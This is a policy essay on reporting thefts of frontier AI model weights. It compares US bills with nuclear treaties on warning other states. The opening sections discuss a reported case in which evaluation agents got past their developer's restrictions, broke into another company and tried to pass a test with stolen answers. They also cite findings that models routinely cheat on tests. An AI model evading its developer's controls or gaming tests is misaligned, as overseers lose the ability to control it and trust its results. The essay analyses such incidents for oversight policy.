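The state laws may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that did not happen. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and it has three conditions.

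The first condition is deception. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may have just used every means they could find. Public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The incident took place during an evaluation, but one designed to elicit hacking skill on a set task, and OpenAI had presumably not planned an attack on a real company. The third condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest to meet. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the harm was far below 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

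All three conditions must hold, so a company's lawyers need to find only one that fails. OpenAI published a summary anyway, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. But it did so five days after the victim had gone public, and the summary left out much that a government would want to know. Arnold and Llerena list the missing details, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether there had been earlier warning signs, and how quickly it told the affected companies.

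The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach, because it counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if no one is injured. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe that its models had escaped. The AI Incident Reporting Act lists attempts to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access as incidents. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, unless the behaviour suggests that the model would do the same in ordinary use, so OpenAI would have had some difficulty relying on the exemption.

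Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not cover a similar incident.

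The breach was not a theft of weights, but the result under the state laws would have been much the same if the agents had also copied their own weights to Hugging Face's servers. The first category would have applied only if someone had died or been injured.

### What the recipient could do

A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. California's reports go to an office that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security, and they find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of what a state learns about a company's internal use of its models.

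Both federal bills would send reports to the Department of Commerce, which is closer to the right agency but does not pursue hackers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow the Secretary to share the reports with law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. To investigate whether a developer has complied, the Secretary could also inspect records, subpoena documents and witnesses, take testimony under oath, and order the company to provide what it left out. Investigations could extend abroad where the law allows.

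The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, mentions no comparable subpoena power. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, and could see the annual audits that large developers must commission. The bill's strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. After a theft, such an order might be useful if the intruder were still inside the company's systems, but it would reach only the developer's copy of the model, not the copy on a foreign server.

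In Europe, the AI Office can ask developers for information and for access to their models. An agency would need at least these powers for Ortega's third phase, in which it helps to correct the failures behind an incident.

The government may also hear about a theft from someone other than the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing risk if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen note that California also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. This second protection helps less here, because a company that kept quiet about a harmless-looking theft would not have broken SB 53's reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act would open its confidential reporting system to members of the public. The Under Secretary could review their reports but would not have to.

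### Burden, haste and leaks

Reporting takes money and attention during an emergency, but reporting a theft alone requires little of either. Unless regulations add more, the FRONTIER Act's basic report consists of a date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A security team that has traced the stolen files can write that in an hour, though legal review may take another day.

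The AI Incident Reporting Act would impose a heavier reporting burden because it covers much more than theft. Developers would also have to report models that try to deceive their operators or escape oversight, and models with dangerous new abilities in hacking, weapons or AI research. Some of this behaviour may be common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. The bill exempts some behaviour in tests, but if everyday misbehaviour still produced hundreds of reports, officials would have to find the reports of stolen weights among them. This is an argument for a separate, faster channel for reporting theft, but only a weak argument against a duty to report it.

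Duplicate reporting is a stronger objection. After one theft that led to an injury, a company could owe reports to three American states, Washington and Brussels, each with its own form and deadline. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have reduced the duplication by barring states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Under the revised summary she published in November, state laws that protect the public better than the federal law would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal trigger for theft stayed as it is, it would be stronger than the three state triggers and would presumably replace them.

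The Frontier Model Forum worries about deadlines that assume a company already understands what has happened. Both bills partly address this concern. The deadline starts running only once the company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a strange log entry alone does not trigger it. The FRONTIER Act also lets companies amend their reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires each item only "to the extent known", requires supplements as the facts emerge, and directs the Secretary to design the system to handle incomplete first reports. If Fireworks AI had reported under such a rule in October, it would have reported its later discovery about customers' models in a routine supplement.

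Arnold and Llerena would give companies slightly more leeway. Where a quick report would interfere with stopping the attack, they suggest requiring only a simple notice, with a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. They think companies could take longer to report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and that only a small group of the most severe incidents need a rapid response. A theft of dangerous weights seems to belong in that group, because every day gives the thief more time to copy them again.

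Leaks are a more serious worry. Reports on how intruders got into AI companies would help later intruders, and governments also get hacked. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but it would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive the reports, which could add dozens of offices with uneven security. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests, but it would require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Neither bill specifies how much detail these wider audiences should get. A sensible regulation would limit them to the fact of the theft and reserve details of the method of entry for investigators.

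A company may also fear that its own report will be used against it. The AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest safe harbour of any rule in the table:

- Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand it in discovery.
- No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it.
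- Sending the report does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

Despite these protections, agencies may use the information to respond to a danger, the Secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone who can prove the company's negligence from other evidence may sue. These terms address most of the worries lawyers would have in a voluntary system, and they make the Forum's argument about candour much weaker. The drawback is that if a report revealed that a developer had kept its most dangerous model behind a single password, the government could not use that report as grounds for stricter rules on the company. It would have to establish the same fact from another source.

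Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no safe harbour like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential, but a developer could reasonably fear that the attorneys general who receive its report will search it for violations. If Congress wants early and frank reports, the safe harbour is the part of the AI Incident Reporting Act most worth adding to the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without the ban on using the information for regulation.

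### Where the bills stand

Neither federal bill has made it out of committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and referrals to two committees on 23 July. That bill's sponsors have not yet released the full text of the November revision, so the reporting clause may change.

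A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if they have not passed by then, though their ideas may fare better. Democrats have said that they want rules for AI, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing them will be difficult, since President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged companies to police themselves. A duty to report theft is among the easier rules to agree on, because it does not slow down any model and appeals to people who worry about China as well as to people who worry about AI.

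### Where the report stops

A company owes all these duties to a government that has authority over it. In the hypothetical case, the FRONTIER Act would require the company to report two foreign addresses to an American official by Thursday. The governments of the two countries where the servers are located, and of a third country whose hospitals use the vulnerable software, would learn of the addresses only if that official, or someone the official told, passed them on.

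Neither the AI Incident Reporting Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to warn a foreign government, and the protections that reassure developers could hinder such a warning. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary share reports with other "agencies", defined as agencies of the United States. The Secretary could perhaps warn a foreign government under the clause that allows use of the information against a risk to American security or public safety, but that clause does not cover a risk only to foreigners. The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule leaves it unclear whether a foreign official could qualify. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with outside countries under agreements, as Arnold and Llerena point out, but does not require them to.

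## The case for a duty between states, modelled on nuclear treaties

Neither American bill would require officials to warn a foreign government about stolen weights. Supporters of a duty between states would close this gap with a treaty. A state that learned of a theft, or a credible threat of one, would have to warn the other states concerned. It would also have to help any that asked, or at least answer them promptly.

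### Why a state would owe a warning

A thief with a fast connection can send a terabyte of model weights across an ocean in less than an hour. The thief can then run the model in one country to attack hospitals in a second, while the developer is in a third. The hospitals' government has no contract with the developer and cannot subpoena its records. Unless the developer chooses to warn it, that government depends on another government to do so.

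The developer's government may keep quiet about a theft because it is embarrassed or wants to protect an intelligence source. *AI Security Priorities* says that a theft by a rival power could wipe out years of a country's technological lead. A government that shares this view may not want other states to know that a copy is loose, since some of them might go looking for it. A treaty would commit governments to disclosing thefts before any of them has a particular theft to hide.

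Very few countries have frontier developers, so most warnings would come from the same two or three governments. Those governments would get help in return, which they would need because a thief can rent servers in almost any country with large data centres, and only that country's police can seize them. This exchange seems the best reason for a state like the United States to join.

States have already accepted duties of this kind for disease outbreaks and nuclear dangers. Three nuclear treaties contain a duty to warn, and the United States and China belong to all three. The Nuclear Material Convention is the closest model for model weights because theft alone triggers the duty.

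### Article 5, clause by clause

Negotiators in Vienna adopted the Convention in October 1979 and opened it for signature the following March. The original text is in the Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), and the revised one in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The parties agreed on the amendment by consensus, but according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), it took effect only on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years later. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and checks the peaceful use of nuclear energy.)

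Article 5 first requires each party to name a contact point and make it known to the others, either directly or through the IAEA.

The second paragraph applies to "theft, robbery or any other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, or a credible threat of it. It applies even if nobody has been harmed, and the Convention's definition of nuclear material has no minimum quantity. The Convention does not define a credible threat, so each state decides for itself what is credible.

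Once a trigger occurs, a party must act to warn the states "which appear to it to be concerned", and must do so "as soon as possible". The duty also applies to states other than the one that lost the material. If police in another country find a smuggler's store of uranium, their government must give warnings too. In the hypothetical case, one of the two states with the suspicious servers might notice first, and the same wording would bind it. But each state decides for itself which others appear concerned, and "as soon as possible" sets no fixed deadline. A government that told nobody could say that no other state had seemed concerned, and that would be hard to disprove.

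The same paragraph contains the duty to assist. Parties must cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent" with any state that asks for help in recovering and protecting the material. They exchange information, coordinate through diplomatic channels and return what they recover. One purpose of the exchange is to verify "the integrity of the shipping container", which shows that the drafters had the theft of physical objects in mind. Assistance must comply with each party's national law, including any requirement for police to obtain a warrant.

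The 2005 Amendment added a third paragraph, on sabotage. It defines sabotage as a deliberate act against nuclear material or a nuclear facility that could expose people to radiation. If a state knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another state, it must decide on steps to inform that state as soon as possible. A state that suffers sabotage must inform other states if it thinks radiation is likely to affect them. A state asked for help in either case must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it can help, to what extent and on what terms.

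The sabotage paragraph fits stolen weights better than the theft paragraph in two respects. It identifies the states to warn by whether they are likely to be harmed, which is easier to apply than the theft paragraph's term "concerned". It also entitles a state that asks for help to a prompt answer, even if the answer is no. A government trying to protect its hospitals from a stolen model can plan much better after a prompt refusal than while waiting weeks for a reply.

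### What the Convention leaves to each state

Under Article 6, a party does not have to provide information that its own law forbids it to share, or whose release would endanger its security or the protection of nuclear material. In an AI treaty, the same exception for national law could cancel most of the duty. The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule might already excuse the United States from warning a foreign government, and any legislature could widen the exception by passing another secrecy law.

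Since the amendment, the same article has required a state that receives information in confidence to get the sender's consent before passing it to third parties. This does little damage after a nuclear theft, when the people who need the warning are mostly police and border guards. After a theft of weights, they are mostly software companies, banks and hospitals, and having to ask permission before telling each of them would delay an urgent warning.

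The Convention does not apply to nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes", or to a facility that contains such material. If someone stole plutonium from a weapons laboratory, the government would owe no warning under Article 5, although the thief might be as dangerous as one who stole civilian material.

The Convention does not provide for outside inspections. Article 2 places responsibility for physical protection "entirely" with each state, and the amended treaty calls for the state's own authorities to inspect nuclear sites and transport. IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites under other agreements, mainly to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Anita Nilsson, who ran the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, calls nuclear security "a solely national responsibility" in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International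 Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025). The IAEA offers guidance and peer reviews.

If one party thinks another has broken the treaty, the two must first negotiate. Either can then demand arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, unless one of them opted out of this procedure when it joined.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. A duty to warn requires much less of a state, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to evade.

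### An accident treaty and a terrorism treaty

States adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. The Soviet Union had told its neighbours nothing about the disaster until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. The third treaty, the *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (Centre for International Law, 2005), treats nuclear terrorism as a crime that states should prevent and prosecute together.

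| Duty | Trigger | Speed | Who must hear | Exceptions for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Material Convention, theft | Unlawful taking of material, or a credible threat of it | As soon as possible | States that appear concerned | National law; security |
| Nuclear Material Convention, sabotage | Credible threat in another state; sabotage at home | As soon as possible | The threatened state; states that radiation is likely to affect | National law; security |
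| Early Notification Convention | Accident with an actual or likely release that may cross a border | "Forthwith" | States that the release affects or may affect, and the IAEA | None |
| Nuclear terrorism convention, Article 7 | Listed crimes, and preparations for them | Without delay | States with jurisdiction over the crime | National law; security |

The duty in the Early Notification Convention starts with a release of radioactive material that has crossed a border or may do so, and "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A theft that releases no radioactive material does not trigger the duty. For weights, the trigger would depend on what counted as a release. If a release meant an attack by the stolen model, the warning would come as late as it does under California's law. If it meant that the weights had left the developer's control, the duty would start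 on the day of the theft, and the convention's phrase "may result" would cover uncertainty about where they had gone.

The rest of the treaty would suit AI well. A state first reports the nature, time and place of the accident, then supplies details from a set list as they become available and updates them as the emergency develops. Contact points must be available at all times. Recipients may use the information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. The treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and does not exclude military reactors, although its list of facilities leaves out nuclear weapons. States have therefore accepted a duty to warn about some military equipment. A companion treaty, adopted on the same day, deals with requests for assistance.

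The Early Notification Convention also took effect quickly. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives the date as 27 October 1986, one month after adoption, and counts 136 parties. Only three states had to agree to be bound for it to enter into force, whereas the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material needed two thirds of that convention's parties.

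Article 7 of the nuclear terrorism convention requires a state to report preparations it has learned of as well as completed crimes. A similar rule for model weights would cover a foreign group that is planning a theft but has not yet attempted it, a case that both American bills miss. But the convention's crimes require intent. Possessing radioactive material is an offence only if the possessor means to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, and in the first days after a theft of weights nobody may know what the thief wants. Article 7 also refers to exchanging "accurate and verified information", which a cautious official could read as a reason to wait. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* lists 120 parties and gives July 2007 as the date the treaty entered into force.

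### Whether states must already warn each other

General international law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, so a new treaty would add less if that law already required a warning. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the approaching ships. One of the principles it relied on was "every State's obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

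This principle fits the hypothetical theft awkwardly. Albania knew of a danger in its own waters, whereas the developer's state knows of a danger that has moved to another state's territory, so the principle may not bind it at all. It applies more naturally to the two states with the servers, but they may not know about the danger. If the developer's state warned them, they could no longer plead ignorance and might then have a duty to act.

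The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts rules for states, came closer to a general duty to warn in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Article 17 requires the state where a hazardous activity takes place to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and to share all the relevant information it has. However, the articles cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences", such as a chemical plant that could poison a river. They may not cover a stolen model used to shut down a foreign hospital, because the physical suffering would result only through software and a criminal's decision. The articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly has commended them to governments, and lawyers disagree about how much of their content already binds states.

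States disagree about whether they have a legal duty to stop others from using their territory for harmful cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and Japan have since said that it is a legal duty. The United Kingdom and the United States said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support such a rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of independent experts, also treats this as a legal duty, but a narrow one. It covers operations with serious consequences for another state, and most of the experts thought that a state did not have to monitor its networks for them.

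The states that accept the duty understand it mainly as a duty to stop an attack under way from their territory. A duty to tell others about a theft before any attack would go much further. The United States, where most frontier developers are, does not accept even the narrower duty. So a state that wanted to be sure of a warning would need a treaty.

### An Article 5 for weights

Adapted for weights, Article 5 might read:

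> 1. Each party shall name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour.
> 2. A party that has good reason to believe that someone has taken the weights of a listed model without authority, or that there is a credible threat of this, shall inform every party it believes to be concerned. It shall do so as soon as possible and within 24 hours, even if no one has yet suffered harm.
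> 3. The warning shall give, as far as the sender knows, the model, its dangerous abilities, the time of the taking, and where any copies may be. The sender shall add new facts as it learns them.
> 4. A party asked to help find, secure or delete a copy, or protect people against its use, shall reply within 48 hours whether it can help and on what terms.
> 5. A party may withhold details that would endanger its security or help another thief, but not the fact of the taking. A recipient may pass the warning to anyone who needs it for protection.
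> 6. Each party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to report to it in time for it to meet these duties.

The triggers and the phrase "appears to it to be concerned" come from the theft paragraph of Article 5. The duty to reply comes from the sabotage paragraph, with a deadline added. The list of contents is a shorter version of the one in the Early Notification Convention. The duty to return recovered material is omitted. The secrecy exception is narrower than the nuclear one, and governments would probably contest it most, because a warning about a credible threat often reveals how an intelligence service learned of it.

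The last paragraph is important because a government cannot warn anyone about a theft it doesn't know about. In the hypothetical case, the developer is sure of the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it had 72 hours to tell its government, as in the FRONTIER Act, and the government then had 24 hours to warn other states, the two states with the servers might not hear until Friday. With a domestic deadline of 24 hours, they would hear by Wednesday. The amended Nuclear Material Convention addresses the same problem by requiring each party to have laws and a competent authority for physical protection.

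### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Much of Article 5 is about recovering stolen material, and nobody can recover weights in that sense, so the emergency has no natural end. A state can close a nuclear case once it has the stolen plutonium back, but with weights the parties would need some other point at which to stop sending updates.

The duty to warn could end once a company publishes an open-weight model as capable as the stolen one, because the thief would no longer have anything special and further warnings would be pointless. But this means a government might have to urgently warn foreign officials about a theft in March, only for another developer to lawfully release an equally dangerous model in September. Nuclear treaties don't face this problem because no company gives uranium away to the public. Supporters can answer that six months' notice is worth having, particularly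 when the model finds software flaws that people need time to repair.

Companies run many nuclear plants as well as frontier AI labs, so licensing is a bigger difference between the two industries than private ownership. Under the amended Convention, each state is expected to license and inspect the operators of its nuclear sites, and the licence holders have the main responsibility for protection. Frontier developers need no comparable licence in the United States, and the US government may not know which models they have, let alone which have been copied.

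The drafters of the nuclear treaty could also define what they were protecting. The Convention lists the relevant isotopes of plutonium and uranium, and an annex sorts them into categories, with two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium in the highest. States have no such list of dangerous models. Existing laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A treaty could instead rely on tests of dangerous abilities, but somebody would have to run them and states would have to trust the results. Until states agree on how to identify dangerous models, "a listed model" in the illustrative clause is undefined.

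The military exclusion would do the most damage if negotiators copied it without changes. A government can store plutonium for weapons separately from plutonium for power stations, but the same model weights can serve both ordinary customers and a defence ministry, and every copy is identical. If military use took a model outside the treaty, a state could exempt its best models by giving the army an account. A better rule would exempt only copies stolen from a military network. Even that might be too broad, since a stolen copy would pose the same danger to a foreign hospital wherever it was taken from.

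### Who supports warnings between states

The closest governments have come to supporting such warnings is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched at a meeting on 9 November 2026. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the third commitment, on information sharing, reporting and early warning, the signatories "recognize the value of" better reporting arrangements, so that news of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and of other "precursor signals" of serious harm, arrives in time. They mention sharing between companies and governments, among companies and, most relevantly, "between governments".

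The declaration does not mention stolen weights, but the theft of a dangerous model would be a serious cyber incident by any normal reading, and a credible threat would fit "precursor signals". However, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing and do not promise to share. They set no deadline, name no contact points, and commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

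Accounts of who signed differ. Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both reported six countries and ten companies, and BetaKit added that others could still join. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By 23 November, Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

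A separate appeal, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, urges governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and make verification possible. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders supported the appeal and that it does not bind them.

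At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework should include, such as common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, but the list does not include a duty to warn. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres did speak of sharing lessons from serious incidents, but these would be shared after the emergency. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that his technology envoy, Amandeep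 Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. The summit's agenda left out military uses of AI.

Chinese institutions have also favoured cooperation through the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a UN-centred system and draws lessons from other fields on how states can govern a danger together. Its publisher's summary refers to clear responsibilities and effective coordination, which could include warnings, but does not mention them. Another non-binding proposal, an action plan released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, more specifically includes a global framework for "threat information sharing", according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

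Five of the states on the Dutch list (Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway) already accept a legal duty not to let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. If they wanted a binding treaty on warnings, they could start one among themselves, as three states were enough to bring the Early Notification Convention into force. The treaty would give them contact points and some practice. But most of the models a thief would want belong to American companies, and the treaty would not bind the United States.

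## The case against a stand-alone duty between states

Two groups oppose a treaty duty to warn. Some people see model theft as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. If they are right, a warning will often help the wrong side. Others want far stricter international controls on AI, and think a state's promise to report thefts is worth little if nobody can check whether the state keeps it.

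### What a warning gives away

Straight after a theft, perhaps only the developer and the thief know that a second copy of the model exists. Once the developer's government warns other states, their intelligence services know too. The copy is probably on a rented server that is much easier to break into than the developer's own systems, and the warning may include the server's address. The warning could therefore help another state steal the weights, even one that could never have stolen them from the developer.

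The details of a warning can also do harm. If the developer reveals that the thief used an administrator's account, people planning to rob other developers learn what to try first. If the developer says when it noticed the copying, a thief who had already been inside the network for two months learns that nobody detected the intrusion during that time. A warning about a credible threat may reveal even more, because the people planning the theft can work out which of their messages an intelligence service must have read.

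A warning could also alert a thief who thinks nobody has noticed the theft. Police who find the server holding the stolen weights may want to watch it quietly for a few days to see who logs in and whether other copies exist. Once alerted, the thief could move the weights elsewhere in under an hour, or start using the model before someone cuts off the server.

The worst case is that the thief is one of the states receiving the warning. Under the illustrative treaty clause, the victim's government could then have to report the theft to the thief within 24 hours. It could leave out a state it suspected, but governments rarely know within a day who is behind an intrusion, and a state that normally gets such warnings might notice that the others had received one. This case is also fairly likely. If the leading American developers can stop most criminals but not the best state hackers, as the *Financial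 Times* report of December 2026 suggests, an outsider who succeeds is probably working for a state.

### Warning allies and punishing thieves

On this view, a state should warn its allies in private and punish the thief. The best-known advocates of this policy are members of Congress. They have been arguing for laws against distillation rather than against a treaty on warnings, but their reasons also apply to such a treaty.

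The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* quotes Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, who calls the copying of American models "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion". In a report, the House committee on China recommends that the Commerce Department treat the copying as industrial espionage, with penalties harsh enough to deter Beijing, and that the Justice Department consider prosecutions. A state that is the victim of espionage does not normally tell the state responsible what it has detected.

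Pat Harrigan, another Republican, makes an economic version of the argument. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that American companies spend enormous sums to stay six to twelve months ahead, while a rival can follow at that distance for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost by copying, save its money, and overtake them when the American market falters. Harrigan's Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides, thinks every month in which China cannot steal American progress gives more time to build safeguards. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, also argues that stopping the copying would allow time to develop American models safely. People in this camp can therefore care about safety as much as supporters of a treaty do, but they think safety depends on the American lead, and that a warning shortens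 the lead if it helps a second rival find the stolen model.

Even Scher and Thiergart (2024), who advocate international agreements, note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cooperation between states might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. The US government could then govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. But that plan depends on nobody stealing the weights, so it offers little guidance on what to do after a theft.

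### The Model Theft Act

The most developed plan for punishing thieves is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. The original text would give the Secretary of State 180 days to determine which foreign companies and people had copied closed American models, how they did it, and which governments helped them. The bill targets China and Russia, though the Secretary could add certain other countries.

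Several consequences could follow:

- The State Department would publish the culprits' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", without revealing any company's confidential information unless the company agreed.
- A committee of agencies would vote on whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist for exports of American technology. It would also consider companies in which an offender owned at least half.
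- The President could freeze offenders' property in the United States, but would not have to.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that the Act would close a loophole in export controls, because a Chinese company that distils an American model needs fewer restricted chips than one that trains its own.

The Act might not cover stolen weights. Its preamble lists weights among the things at risk, but its definition of a "model extraction attack" depends on how the attacker has been "querying" the model, and an intruder can copy the files without querying it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. The definition would need more work before anyone could use it for theft, since it may cover a careless customer but not someone who steals weights.

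The Act also requires a diplomatic strategy for getting allies and partners to help detect and prevent copying. That strategy could include warnings, but the government would choose when to send them. An article in Just Security defends similar discretion over sanctions, arguing that a President who is allowed but not required to impose them can wait, set conditions and bargain. The same reasoning counts against a fixed duty to warn, because a government that must disclose a theft within 24 hours loses the chance to use what it knows to bargain with the thief first.

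The bill won committee approval in April but has not become law. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Hansen was still calling for its passage in mid-November. In the spring it seemed that Congress might attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defence bill. But according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach in early December are about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Act is also missing from the four proposals named as candidates in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Like the two reporting bills, it will lapse on 3 January unless it passes first.

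In practice, the American government has told Beijing a good deal about what it can detect. In April the State Department reportedly instructed its diplomats to warn foreign governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing (Just Security). In July a top White House official publicly accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). These messages were protests, and American companies had already made similar accusations in public, so the government gave up little by sending them. Still, the officials who think of model theft as espionage were willing to give up some secrecy when they expected an accusation to be useful.

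### What a warning can leave out

Supporters of a duty can answer much of the strategic objection by limiting what warnings reveal. The illustrative clause already lets a sender withhold how the thief got in and how the developer noticed. The sender could also give the servers' addresses only to the states where the servers are, and the treaty could allow a few hours' delay while police in those states try to seize the servers.

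Any warning, however it is drafted, reveals that a stolen copy exists and that somebody has noticed. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on who the thief is. If a criminal gang has the model, even governments that dislike each other all have hospitals and banks to protect. If a state's intelligence service has it, that state learns only that its operation was detected, and all the other recipients can still prepare. On the first day, the thief's identity may be unknown. That is a good reason to let the sender decide whom to warn, as the Nuclear Material Convention does, but a weaker reason to have no duty, because hospitals need to repair their software whoever the thief is.

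### Rivals that have warned each other

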